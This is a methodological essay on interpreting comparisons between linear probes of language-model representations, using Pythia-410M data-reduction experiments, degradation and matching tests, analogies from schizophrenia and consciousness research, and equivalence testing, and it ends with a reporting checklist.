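Wang and colleagues tested the effect of probe quality on the part-of-speech task in Pythia-410M, at layers 5, 13 and 21 of 24. The full training set has about 177,000 words. They drew three random samples at each reduced size, with the same tag proportions as the full set. On every sample they trained a real probe and a control probe, and the control probe's random tags were the same at every size.

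The table gives the median across the three layers, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. The peak is the highest value over the 19 checkpoints, relative to the peak with full data. The rank correlation measures how similar the ranking of the checkpoints is with reduced and full data.

| Share of data | Accuracy | Peak Optimization Engagement | Rank correlation | Peak Concept Energy | Rank correlation |
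|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 1.73 (1.15–1.76) | 0.79 (0.64–1.00) | 1.14 (0.97–1.15) | 0.93 (0.87–0.96) |
| 1/16 | 0.77 (0.77–0.77) | 2.59 (1.30–3.50) | 0.63 (0.29–0.96) | 0.98 (0.93–1.09) | 0.91 (0.86–0.95) |
| 1/64 | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 3.07 (1.25–4.49) | 0.55 (0.21–0.98) | 1.06 (0.71–1.27) | 0.88 (0.86–0.96) |

A researcher who compared two tasks on Optimization Engagement alone could therefore find a higher value for one simply because its probes had less training data. Checking accuracy would do little to reveal this, since cutting the data to a quarter lowered accuracy by only two points but raised the peak by 73%. The accuracy figures are medians over all 19 checkpoints, including the earliest, so they don't describe the probes at the peak.

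Because the measure is a logarithm, tripling it does not triple the share of the gradient. If the real probe's peak value rose from 0.20 with full data to 0.61 with 1/64 of the data, its share of the gradient would rise from 1.15 to 1.53 times that of a random subspace, an increase of about a third.

In the same example, subtracting the control value appears to offset most of the effect of weakening the probes. With full data, the control probes for parts of speech had negative Optimization Engagement. If the control value was −0.30 at the peak, Concept Energy was 0.50. For Concept Energy to rise by only 6%, to 0.53, the control value must have risen to 0.08, an increase almost as large as the real probe's. If the researcher had weakened only the real probe and kept the old control, Concept Energy would have been 0.91, nearly double its original value.

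The subtraction works less well in individual layers. The median of three layers is only the middle value, and with 1/64 of the data, the peaks in the other two layers were 29% below and 27% above their full-data values. A 25% difference between two tasks' Concept Energy could therefore still come from probe quality.

A control also doesn't help when an error affects it more than the real probe. Wang and colleagues found that the constant term in some text-statistic probes had too little training time to reach the average target. The weights partly compensated by aligning with the mean activation. The control probe had almost nothing else to learn, so its weights pointed mostly in that direction, while the real probe's weights also followed the labels. For the log-probability given the previous token, the error raised the control's Optimization Engagement from 0.14 to 0.65 and lowered Concept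 Energy from 0.38 to 0.16. Subtracting the average from the targets before training fixed the problem.

### Why a weaker probe might score higher

Random error alone should have moved the probe's subspace closer to a random one and its Optimization Engagement closer to zero. Something else must have raised the Optimization Engagement, and Wang and colleagues did not test what it was.

One candidate is the length of training. Every probe went through its data ten times in batches of 256 words, so a probe trained on the full data got about 6,900 updates, while one trained on 1/64 of it got only about 110. The probes with the smallest training sets therefore also stopped training early.

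This could matter because the most accurate linear probe turns away from the difference of means towards low-variance directions (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) notes that stopping gradient descent early delays the contribution of those directions. A briefly trained probe would therefore stay closer to the difference of means.

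The loss may be more sensitive along that difference. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that difference-of-means probes for true and false statements were about as accurate as logistic regression probes but influenced the model's outputs more. A briefly trained control probe would also tend to align with high-variance directions, which would explain why its Optimization Engagement rose too.

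The explanation is incomplete because the result about early stopping is for ordinary gradient descent, while Wang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. Repeating the test with 6,900 updates at every sample size would show whether the small samples or the short training caused the rise.

### Probes fitted on separate halves

The main study calculates Concept Energy and selectivity from the same probes, so a chance feature of one fit could affect both curves and make their timing look related. To check this, Wang and colleagues divided the training sentences into two halves of about 88,000 words each and fitted separate real and control probes on each half at all 24 layers. They compared the Concept Energy peak from one half with the steepest rise in selectivity from the other.

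In the original analysis, the peak came 3% earlier in training than the rise. In the two pairings, it came about 14% and 15% later. The study counts the peak and the rise as coinciding if their steps differ by a factor of less than about 1.41, so all three results qualify.

Across layers, the Concept Energy curves from the two halves had a median rank correlation of 0.93 (interquartile range 0.88 to 0.96). The first peak fell on the same checkpoint in 23 of 24 layers. In the remaining layer, layer 8, it fell on neighbouring checkpoints, step 256 for one half and step 512 for the other.

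This is good evidence that the curve is reproducible with plenty of data. It is weaker evidence that the directions are reproducible, since two different subspaces can capture similar shares of the gradient. Said and colleagues compared the directions themselves and found accurate probes with poorly reproducible directions. The halves are 32 times as large as the smallest training sets in the data-reduction test, so their agreement does not show that weak probes would give the same timing.

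Parts of speech are an easy case for timing as well. In Pythia-410M, their Concept Energy had a single peak in every layer. Across all 12 tasks, 45% of the curves had more than one peak, as did 75% of the curves for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. When a curve has several peaks, a small change in the probe can make a different one count as the first.

### Using fewer directions

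The probes for the 12 tasks also use different numbers of directions, from 1 for text statistics to 15 for parts of speech and more for grammatical relations. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated Concept Energy using only the strongest 1, 4, 8 or 12 directions of the part-of-speech probes fitted on the halves.

Concept Energy was usually higher with fewer directions, because the measure averages over directions and the leading ones capture more of the gradient than the rest. A task with one direction can therefore score higher than a task with 15, even if the loss is equally sensitive to both concepts.

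Fewer directions also make the measure noisier. If the gradient were spread evenly over P directions, the Optimization Engagement of m random directions would have a standard deviation of about

√(2(1/P − 1/d) / m) / ln 2.

For an uneven gradient, P is the effective number of directions, which has a median of about 85 in Pythia-410M. With d = 1,024, the formula gives 0.21 for one direction and 0.05 for 15 directions.

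| Directions | Rank correlation with all 15 | First peak at the same checkpoint | Noise | Concept Energy / noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 42% | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 81% | 0.11 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 98% | 0.08 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.06 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.05 | 8.4 |

With four or more directions, the number of directions changes the size of the peak but hardly changes its timing. With one direction, the first peak moved in more than half of the curves, mostly to a neighbouring checkpoint. Five of the 12 tasks have only one direction, so their peaks are probably less certain than those for parts of speech.

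Most of the noise comes from the control probes. When Wang and colleagues changed only the random seed, the Optimization Engagement of the control probes varied about eight times as much as that of the real ones. Averaging over more control probes is therefore a better use of computation than averaging over more real ones.

### From one task to a comparison between tasks

Another test covered all 12 tasks in Pythia-410M. Leaving the mean activation in the probe's inputs did not change which tasks had the Concept Energy peak before the steepest rise in selectivity, but it did change the gaps between the two. For the log-probability of a token, the peak came 34% of the way from the start of training to the steepest rise with the mean removed, and 64% of the way with it left in.

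The definition of the event mattered much more. Concept Energy led in 11 Pythia-410M tasks when the event was the first peak, in 8 when it was the highest peak, and in 4 when it was the step at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated. Timing may be less sensitive to probe quality than size is, but Wang and colleagues did not report when the peaks occurred in the data-reduction test, where timing would have mattered most.

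That test also covers only one task, in one model and at three layers, and parts of speech are the one task in Pythia-410M for which Concept Energy did not lead. It also doesn't weaken one task's probe to match the quality of another's. The first and last rows of the table of text statistics would suit such a test because both probes have one direction. A researcher could weaken the probe for the log-probability of a token, along with its control, until its direction was as unreliable as that of the probe with an R² of 0.16, and see how far its Concept Energy fell from 1.01 towards 0.11.

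## What the result of a degradation test does and does not show

The researcher weakens the tense probe to the sarcasm probe's reliability, then compares the new gap between the tasks with the old one. In the running example, the researcher weakens probe A by training it on 50 examples per class instead of 200. The table gives the cosines with the exact reference direction for five sets of true values.

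| True cosines (A, B) | Measured at full strength | Measured after matching | Gap between the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.47, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.32 | Vanishes |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.21 | Shrinks |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.27, 0.32 | Reverses |
| 0.41, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.22, 0.32 | Appears |
| 0.30, 0.60 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.16, 0.32 | Persists and grows |

The fourth row is a reason to run the test even when the original comparison found no difference.

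### If the difference vanishes

If degrading the better probe removes the gap, then unequal probe quality is enough to produce it, so the gap is no longer good evidence that the tasks differ. Suppose Aamir and Bin Adil weakened their direction for Qwen2.5-7B and found that removing it no longer had an effect. They would know that a poor probe could explain the null result in Llama-3.1-8B, but not whether it was the actual cause.

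The result also doesn't show that the model represents the two tasks alike. In the first row, both directions have the same true cosine with the reference, but task A's classes are twice as far apart as task B's. The tasks could differ in many other ways that the cosine doesn't measure.

A real difference may also have become too small to detect. At a reliability of 0.29, a true difference of 0.10 between the cosines appears as 0.05. If the weakened probe's result still clearly differs from the results for random directions, the researcher can collect more sarcasm data, or correct both cosines for attenuation, to see whether a difference reappears.

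### If the difference shrinks

The percentage of the gap that probe quality appears to explain depends on which probe is changed to match the other. In the second row, degrading the other probe to match the sarcasm probe shrinks the gap from 0.26 to 0.11, or by 58%, but improving the sarcasm probe would have shrunk it by only 39%. The ratio of the two cosines is a better summary because it is 1.5 either way. It also equals the ratio of the true values, since equal reliabilities shrink both cosines by the same factor.

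The remaining gap could come from an imperfect match. If the researcher estimates task B's reliability as 0.35 when it is really 0.29, they will stop weakening probe A too early, and two true cosines of 0.60 will appear as 0.35 and 0.32. Repeating the test at both ends of the interval for task B's reliability shows whether such an error could explain the remaining gap.

### If the difference persists or reverses

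Weakening probe A should lower its cosine. If the outcome does not change at all, the researcher should first check that the reliability fell. If the reliability did fall, the outcome probably does not depend on random error in the direction. The gap may then be real, or it may come from a systematic error, such as a genre shortcut in one dataset or a token position that suits only one task. Weakening a probe adds random error, so it can't expose such errors, but paired examples and classifiers trained on the text alone can.

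Sometimes the direction of the gap is enough to rule out attenuation as its cause, without any test. In the last row, task B has the higher cosine even though its probe is less reliable. Attenuation shrinks task B's cosine more than task A's, so it cannot have created this gap.

*Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of first-episode schizophrenia, makes the same argument. Patients had a deficit on one test of cognitive control, the AX-CPT, but did relatively well on another, the Stroop test. The study estimated how much of the variance in scores came from real differences between people, because tests with more of this variance tend to show larger deficits. This variance was estimated to be over five times higher for the Stroop test's critical trials than for the corresponding AX-CPT trials, so the measurement artefact should have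 made the Stroop deficit look larger.

This argument needs a good measure of how well each test detects real differences. In the simulations of *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), the estimate that the schizophrenia study used explained only about 10% of the variance in an ideal index. The argument also requires knowing whether the error raises or lowers the measured value. In the Pythia experiment, Optimization Engagement rose as the probes got weaker, so the artefact would be expected to produce a higher value for the task with the worse probe.

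When matching reverses the order of the tasks, it may have over-corrected, especially if the researcher matched on F1. If they matched on reliability, a reversal suggests that task B's true cosine is higher. Improving the sarcasm probe should then also put task B higher. In the third row, it would give measured cosines of 0.39 for task A and 0.47 for task B.

### When a weak probe is part of the finding

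A critic could object that the sarcasm probe may be weak because the model encodes sarcasm weakly, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If so, the probe's low F1 is part of the finding, and weakening the tense probe until the tasks look alike removes a real effect.

The objection is right for some claims and wrong for others, depending on how the model's representation affects the result. A small class separation lowers F1 both because the classes overlap and because the direction is harder to estimate. The estimate also depends on dataset size and label accuracy, which are not properties of the model.

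Only estimation error shrinks the measured cosine, and in the two-Gaussian model the true cosine does not depend on separation. Matching on reliability therefore removes the distortion without changing the true cosines or the separations. This is the right control for a claim about cosines, because weak encoding makes the directions look less aligned than they are.

If the claim is that the model encodes tense more strongly than sarcasm, the difference in class separation is the finding, and matching on F1 would erase it. The researcher should instead estimate the class separation for each task, subtract the part that comes from estimation error, and compare the results, which are 4 and 2 in the running example.

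Direction removal is harder to interpret. After matching on reliability, removal takes away 29% of the class difference in both tasks, but that 29% is a distance of 1.1 in task A and 0.6 in task B. If the model's behaviour depends on the distance, removing the tense direction (task A) will still have about twice the effect of removing the task B direction.

Whether that remaining effect is an artefact depends on the question. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a parallel in which education affects income partly through occupation. Controlling for occupation underestimates the total effect of education on income, but it is correct if you want the effect of education apart from occupation. A researcher who asks how much behaviour depends on tense, as the model encodes it, should keep the difference in separation. One who asks how strongly the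 model responds to a change of a given size should also make the two changes equally large.

| Claim about the two tasks | What to equalise | Does matching on F1 over-control? |
|---|---|---|
| One direction aligns more closely with a reference | Reliability | Yes, if the separations differ |
| The model encodes one concept more strongly | Number of examples and label quality | Yes, it removes the finding |
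| Behaviour depends more on one concept as encoded | Reliability | Yes, if the separations differ |
| The model responds more to a change of a given size | Reliability and the size of the change | Yes, if the separations differ |
| Two authors differ more in one concept than in the other | Recall and false-positive rate | No, if both error rates match |

Matching two probes on reliability can be meaningless when one of the concepts is encoded nonlinearly. If sarcasm depends on whether two tones disagree, sarcastic and sincere sentences can have the same mean activation. A difference-of-means probe then has no direction to find, and its reliability will be close to zero. Degrading the tense probe to match it would reduce the tense direction to noise, which guarantees that the difference between the tasks vanishes. The researcher should try a nonlinear probe on sarcasm before matching the two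 probes.

### Specific deficits in schizophrenia

Psychologists studying schizophrenia faced a version of this problem. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. In a 1973 article, Chapman and Chapman argued that artefacts made the findings of most such studies hard to interpret. If patients have a general deficit, the more reliable of two tests will show a larger deficit, and a researcher may mistake the difference for a specific deficit in whatever that test measures.

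Suppose patients' true ability is one standard deviation below that of healthy people on two tests, one with a reliability of 0.90 and the other 0.50. Random error widens the spread of the observed scores, so the deficit, measured in units of that spread, is multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. It appears as 0.95 on the first test and 0.71 on the second. The cosine between an estimated probe direction and an exact reference shrinks by the same factor.

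The Chapmans had studied disordered thought for almost ten years when they came to the problem. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman (1984) recall that contradictory findings in the field puzzled them, and that they began to suspect some of their own results reflected the general deficit. They recommended matching tests on reliability, difficulty and the distribution of scores, using only healthy people to set the match. In *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, Strauss (2001) later applied the same principle to any comparison of two groups on two tasks.

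The closest equivalent for probes is a study of whether fine-tuning damages a model's representation of sarcasm more than its representation of tense. The original model takes the place of the healthy group. The researcher would match the two probing setups on the original model, then use the same setups on the fine-tuned one. Matching them again after fine-tuning could hide the damage they want to measure.

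An alternative to matching at one level of performance is to use the whole curve that relates performance to stimulus strength. *Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, recommends this because a shallow slope reveals an unreliable measurement. Plotting the outcome at every step of probe degradation has a similar advantage over reporting only the matched point.

### Performance matching in consciousness research

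Researchers who study consciousness compare brain activity when people are aware of a stimulus with activity when they are not. But people usually perform better when they are aware of it. In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco argue that if performance isn't matched, the comparison may pick out the brain activity behind perception in general instead of consciousness.

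In a 2006 experiment, Lau and Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a second image that masked it. Two delays before the mask gave similar accuracy, but people reported seeing the shape more often with one of them. Of the brain areas whose activity distinguished correct from incorrect answers, only one, in the prefrontal cortex, also differed in activity between the two delays.

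The case for matching rests partly on blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can be up to 90% correct when they guess what is there. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau take this as evidence that awareness and performance are different, so that it makes sense to control for one when studying the other.

Schwitzgebel replies that two things can vary separately even when one is a component of the other. People are 1 to 2 cm taller in the morning than at night, although their bones are no longer. It would still be a mistake to control for bone length when testing whether height helps in basketball. According to one leading theory, a perception is conscious when the brain makes it widely available for tasks such as reasoning and report. If telling stimuli apart is one of those tasks, matching performance removes part of consciousness.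 Morales and colleagues accept that, on such a theory, matching might "eliminate too much".

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Michel replied that some control is clearly necessary. Without one, an experimenter could remove awareness by asking people to close their eyes, and every visual ability would seem to require consciousness. He also noted that some differences remain after matching, and asked critics for a principled way to tell when performance is a confound.

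There are reasons both for and against matching probes on F1. Removing a direction with almost no reliability hardly changes the concept that the researcher meant to remove, so the test provides little evidence about that concept. But F1 also depends on class separation, which may be part of the representation under study, so matching on F1 can remove some of the difference that the researcher wants to measure. The choice is easier than in consciousness research because researchers can estimate separation and reliability separately.

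Morales and colleagues also warn against matching by selection. Keeping only the correct trials makes accuracy 100% both with and without awareness, but some of the correct answers without awareness will be lucky guesses. A researcher who drops the hardest sarcasm sentences until the two F1 scores agree makes the same mistake, because dropping sentences doesn't improve the sarcasm direction.

Every way of matching leaves some other difference between the conditions. Morales and colleagues therefore suggest combining experiments that have different confounds. For probes, a researcher could weaken the tense probe in one analysis and improve the sarcasm probe in another. A result that holds in both analyses is more convincing than a result from either one alone.

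### F1 near its ceiling

Two probes can have the same drop in F1 but differ in how sensitive they are to losing training data. When the training set falls from 200 to 50 examples per class, F1 drops by 0.08 in both tasks, from 0.94 to 0.86 for task A and from 0.70 to 0.62 for task B. Measured by the distance between the class means along the probe direction, which signal detection theory calls d′, task A loses twice as much as task B, falling from 3.1 to 2.1 while task B falls from 1.1 to 0.6. The difference doesn't show up in F1 because F1 changes little near its maximum of 1.

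Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory research. The probability of recalling a word is only an indirect measure of the information in memory. Loftus showed that when this probability falls more over time in one condition than in another, information could be lost faster in that condition, at the same rate in both, or faster in the other, depending on the curve that relates recall probability to information. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the larger drop alone that people forget faster in that condition.

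When researchers know only that the measured score rises with the underlying quantity, they can safely interpret an interaction only if the order of the conditions changes (a crossover). Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the one that turns d′ into accuracy, does not remove this restriction. Loftus notes that if researchers know the exact curve, they can convert the scores and analyse the underlying quantity directly. If a probe errs equally often on both classes and its scores in each class are Gaussian with equal spread, d′ is twice the normal quantile of its accuracy.

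Avoiding scores near 0 or 1 doesn't remove the problem. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) describes ceiling effects as one sign of a more general difficulty and illustrates it with a 100 km drive. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when starting from 40 km/h but about 14 minutes when starting from 60 km/h.

The fine-tuning example has the same ambiguity. If fine-tuning reduces the class separation by 1 in both tasks, the best possible F1 falls from 0.98 to 0.93 for tense and from 0.84 to 0.69 for sarcasm. The loss for sarcasm seems more than three times as large as the loss for tense in F1, the same size in separation, and twice as large as a proportion of the original separation. The researcher has to choose the scale that fits the claim and should say whether using another scale changes the conclusion.

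A change of scale cannot remove a crossover if, as Loftus's argument assumes, the same curve applies to every condition. Attenuation can remove one because each probe shrinks its cosine by its own factor, which can reverse the order of the tasks.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose the matched cosines for tasks A and B differ by 0.02. With a standard error of about 0.028, the 95% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.075 and includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But a true difference of 0.10 would appear as 0.053 after matching, and a test with this standard error would miss it about half the time. Lakens (2017), in a primer on equivalence tests, notes that researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because a result is not significant.

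An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin m in advance and runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is above −m, and the other whether it is below +m. If both are significant, the researcher can call the tasks equivalent within the margin. At the 5% level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

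In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.026 to 0.066. If the smallest true difference that mattered were 0.20, the margin after matching would be 0.107, and the tasks would pass the equivalence test. If it were 0.10, the matched margin would be 0.053, and they would fail. The result would then be inconclusive, because the ordinary test found no difference and the equivalence test did not rule out one large enough to matter. These figures treat the match as exact, so a real analysis should resample the whole procedure to get a wider interval that includes the uncertainty in the matching.

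The margin for treating two probes' scores as equal should come from the claim or from a known source of variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether nonlinear and linear probes scored within 0.03 of each other across ten models. That margin was twice the paper's tolerance for score differences among the best three layers. A similar test could help show whether a linear probe is adequate for sarcasm.

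Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial departure from an AUROC of 0.5 could be statistically significant. Instead of choosing an equivalence margin, it reported the smallest one its data could support. Such a margin is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that it only excludes larger effects and does not establish equivalence. One of that paper's replications could exclude only effects beyond 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper called that result inconclusive.

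In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) show how to report a null result from probes. They trained probes on five models to distinguish eight knowledge subjects from eight reasoning subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.78 to 0.81 on subjects held out of training.

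A classifier that used only the text of the questions did almost as well as one that used the activations. With matched settings, the activations' advantage was 0.017 to 0.070, which was not significant in any model. But an advantage of 0.10 would not have been significant either, because 5% of random relabellings of the subjects produced an advantage of at least 0.108 to 0.129, depending on the model.

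Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also planted a known signal to test whether they could detect it. They shifted the activations for one arbitrary group of subjects along ten random directions, one at a time. After they adjusted for the words in the prompts, the probe detected none of the shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations and only five of the ten shifts of 4 standard deviations, a size equal to task A's class separation. They conclude that a non-rejection "cannot be read as equivalence". A researcher running a degradation test could plant a known difference between the tasks and count how often the full procedure finds it.

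The unit of analysis also matters. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad split the subjects alphabetically, a probe trained on examples from every subject scored 0.802, with a p-value of 0.0001. Holding out whole subjects lowered the score to 0.574, which was not significant. In the running example, resampling the sentences gives an interval for only one tense dataset and one sarcasm dataset, so a claim about tense and sarcasm in general needs several datasets for each.

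### What to report

The choice of examples can matter more than the analysis. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how well speech models capture the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowels they compared, but not how many, moved the gap between two representations by an average of 0.146, more than twice the 0.0545 effect they wanted to measure. They distinguish choices that shift every system equally from choices that shift some systems more than others, because only the second kind can change a comparison.

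A paper that compares tasks through probes should therefore report:

- **Data:** the source of each dataset, the number of examples per class in training and testing, the agreement between annotators, and the result with a different choice of examples if one is available.
- **Probes:** the type of probe, the penalty, the token position, and the rule for choosing the layer.
- **Scores:** F1 beside the score for always answering "positive", AUROC, and a learning curve for each task.
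- **Reliability:** the split-half cosine for each direction, its interval, and whether the halves shared topics or sources.
- **Matching:** the quantity that the researcher matched, why it fits the claim, and how closely the two tasks agree on it.
- **Results:** the outcome before matching, at every step of weakening, and for random directions, with each task shown separately.
- **Scale:** the units of the comparison, and whether the conclusion holds in other reasonable units.
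- **Null results:** the equivalence margin, when the researcher chose it, the interval for the difference, and the smallest planted difference that the procedure could reliably detect.
- **Other analyses:** every method of weakening and every matching target that the researcher tried, including those that gave a different answer.
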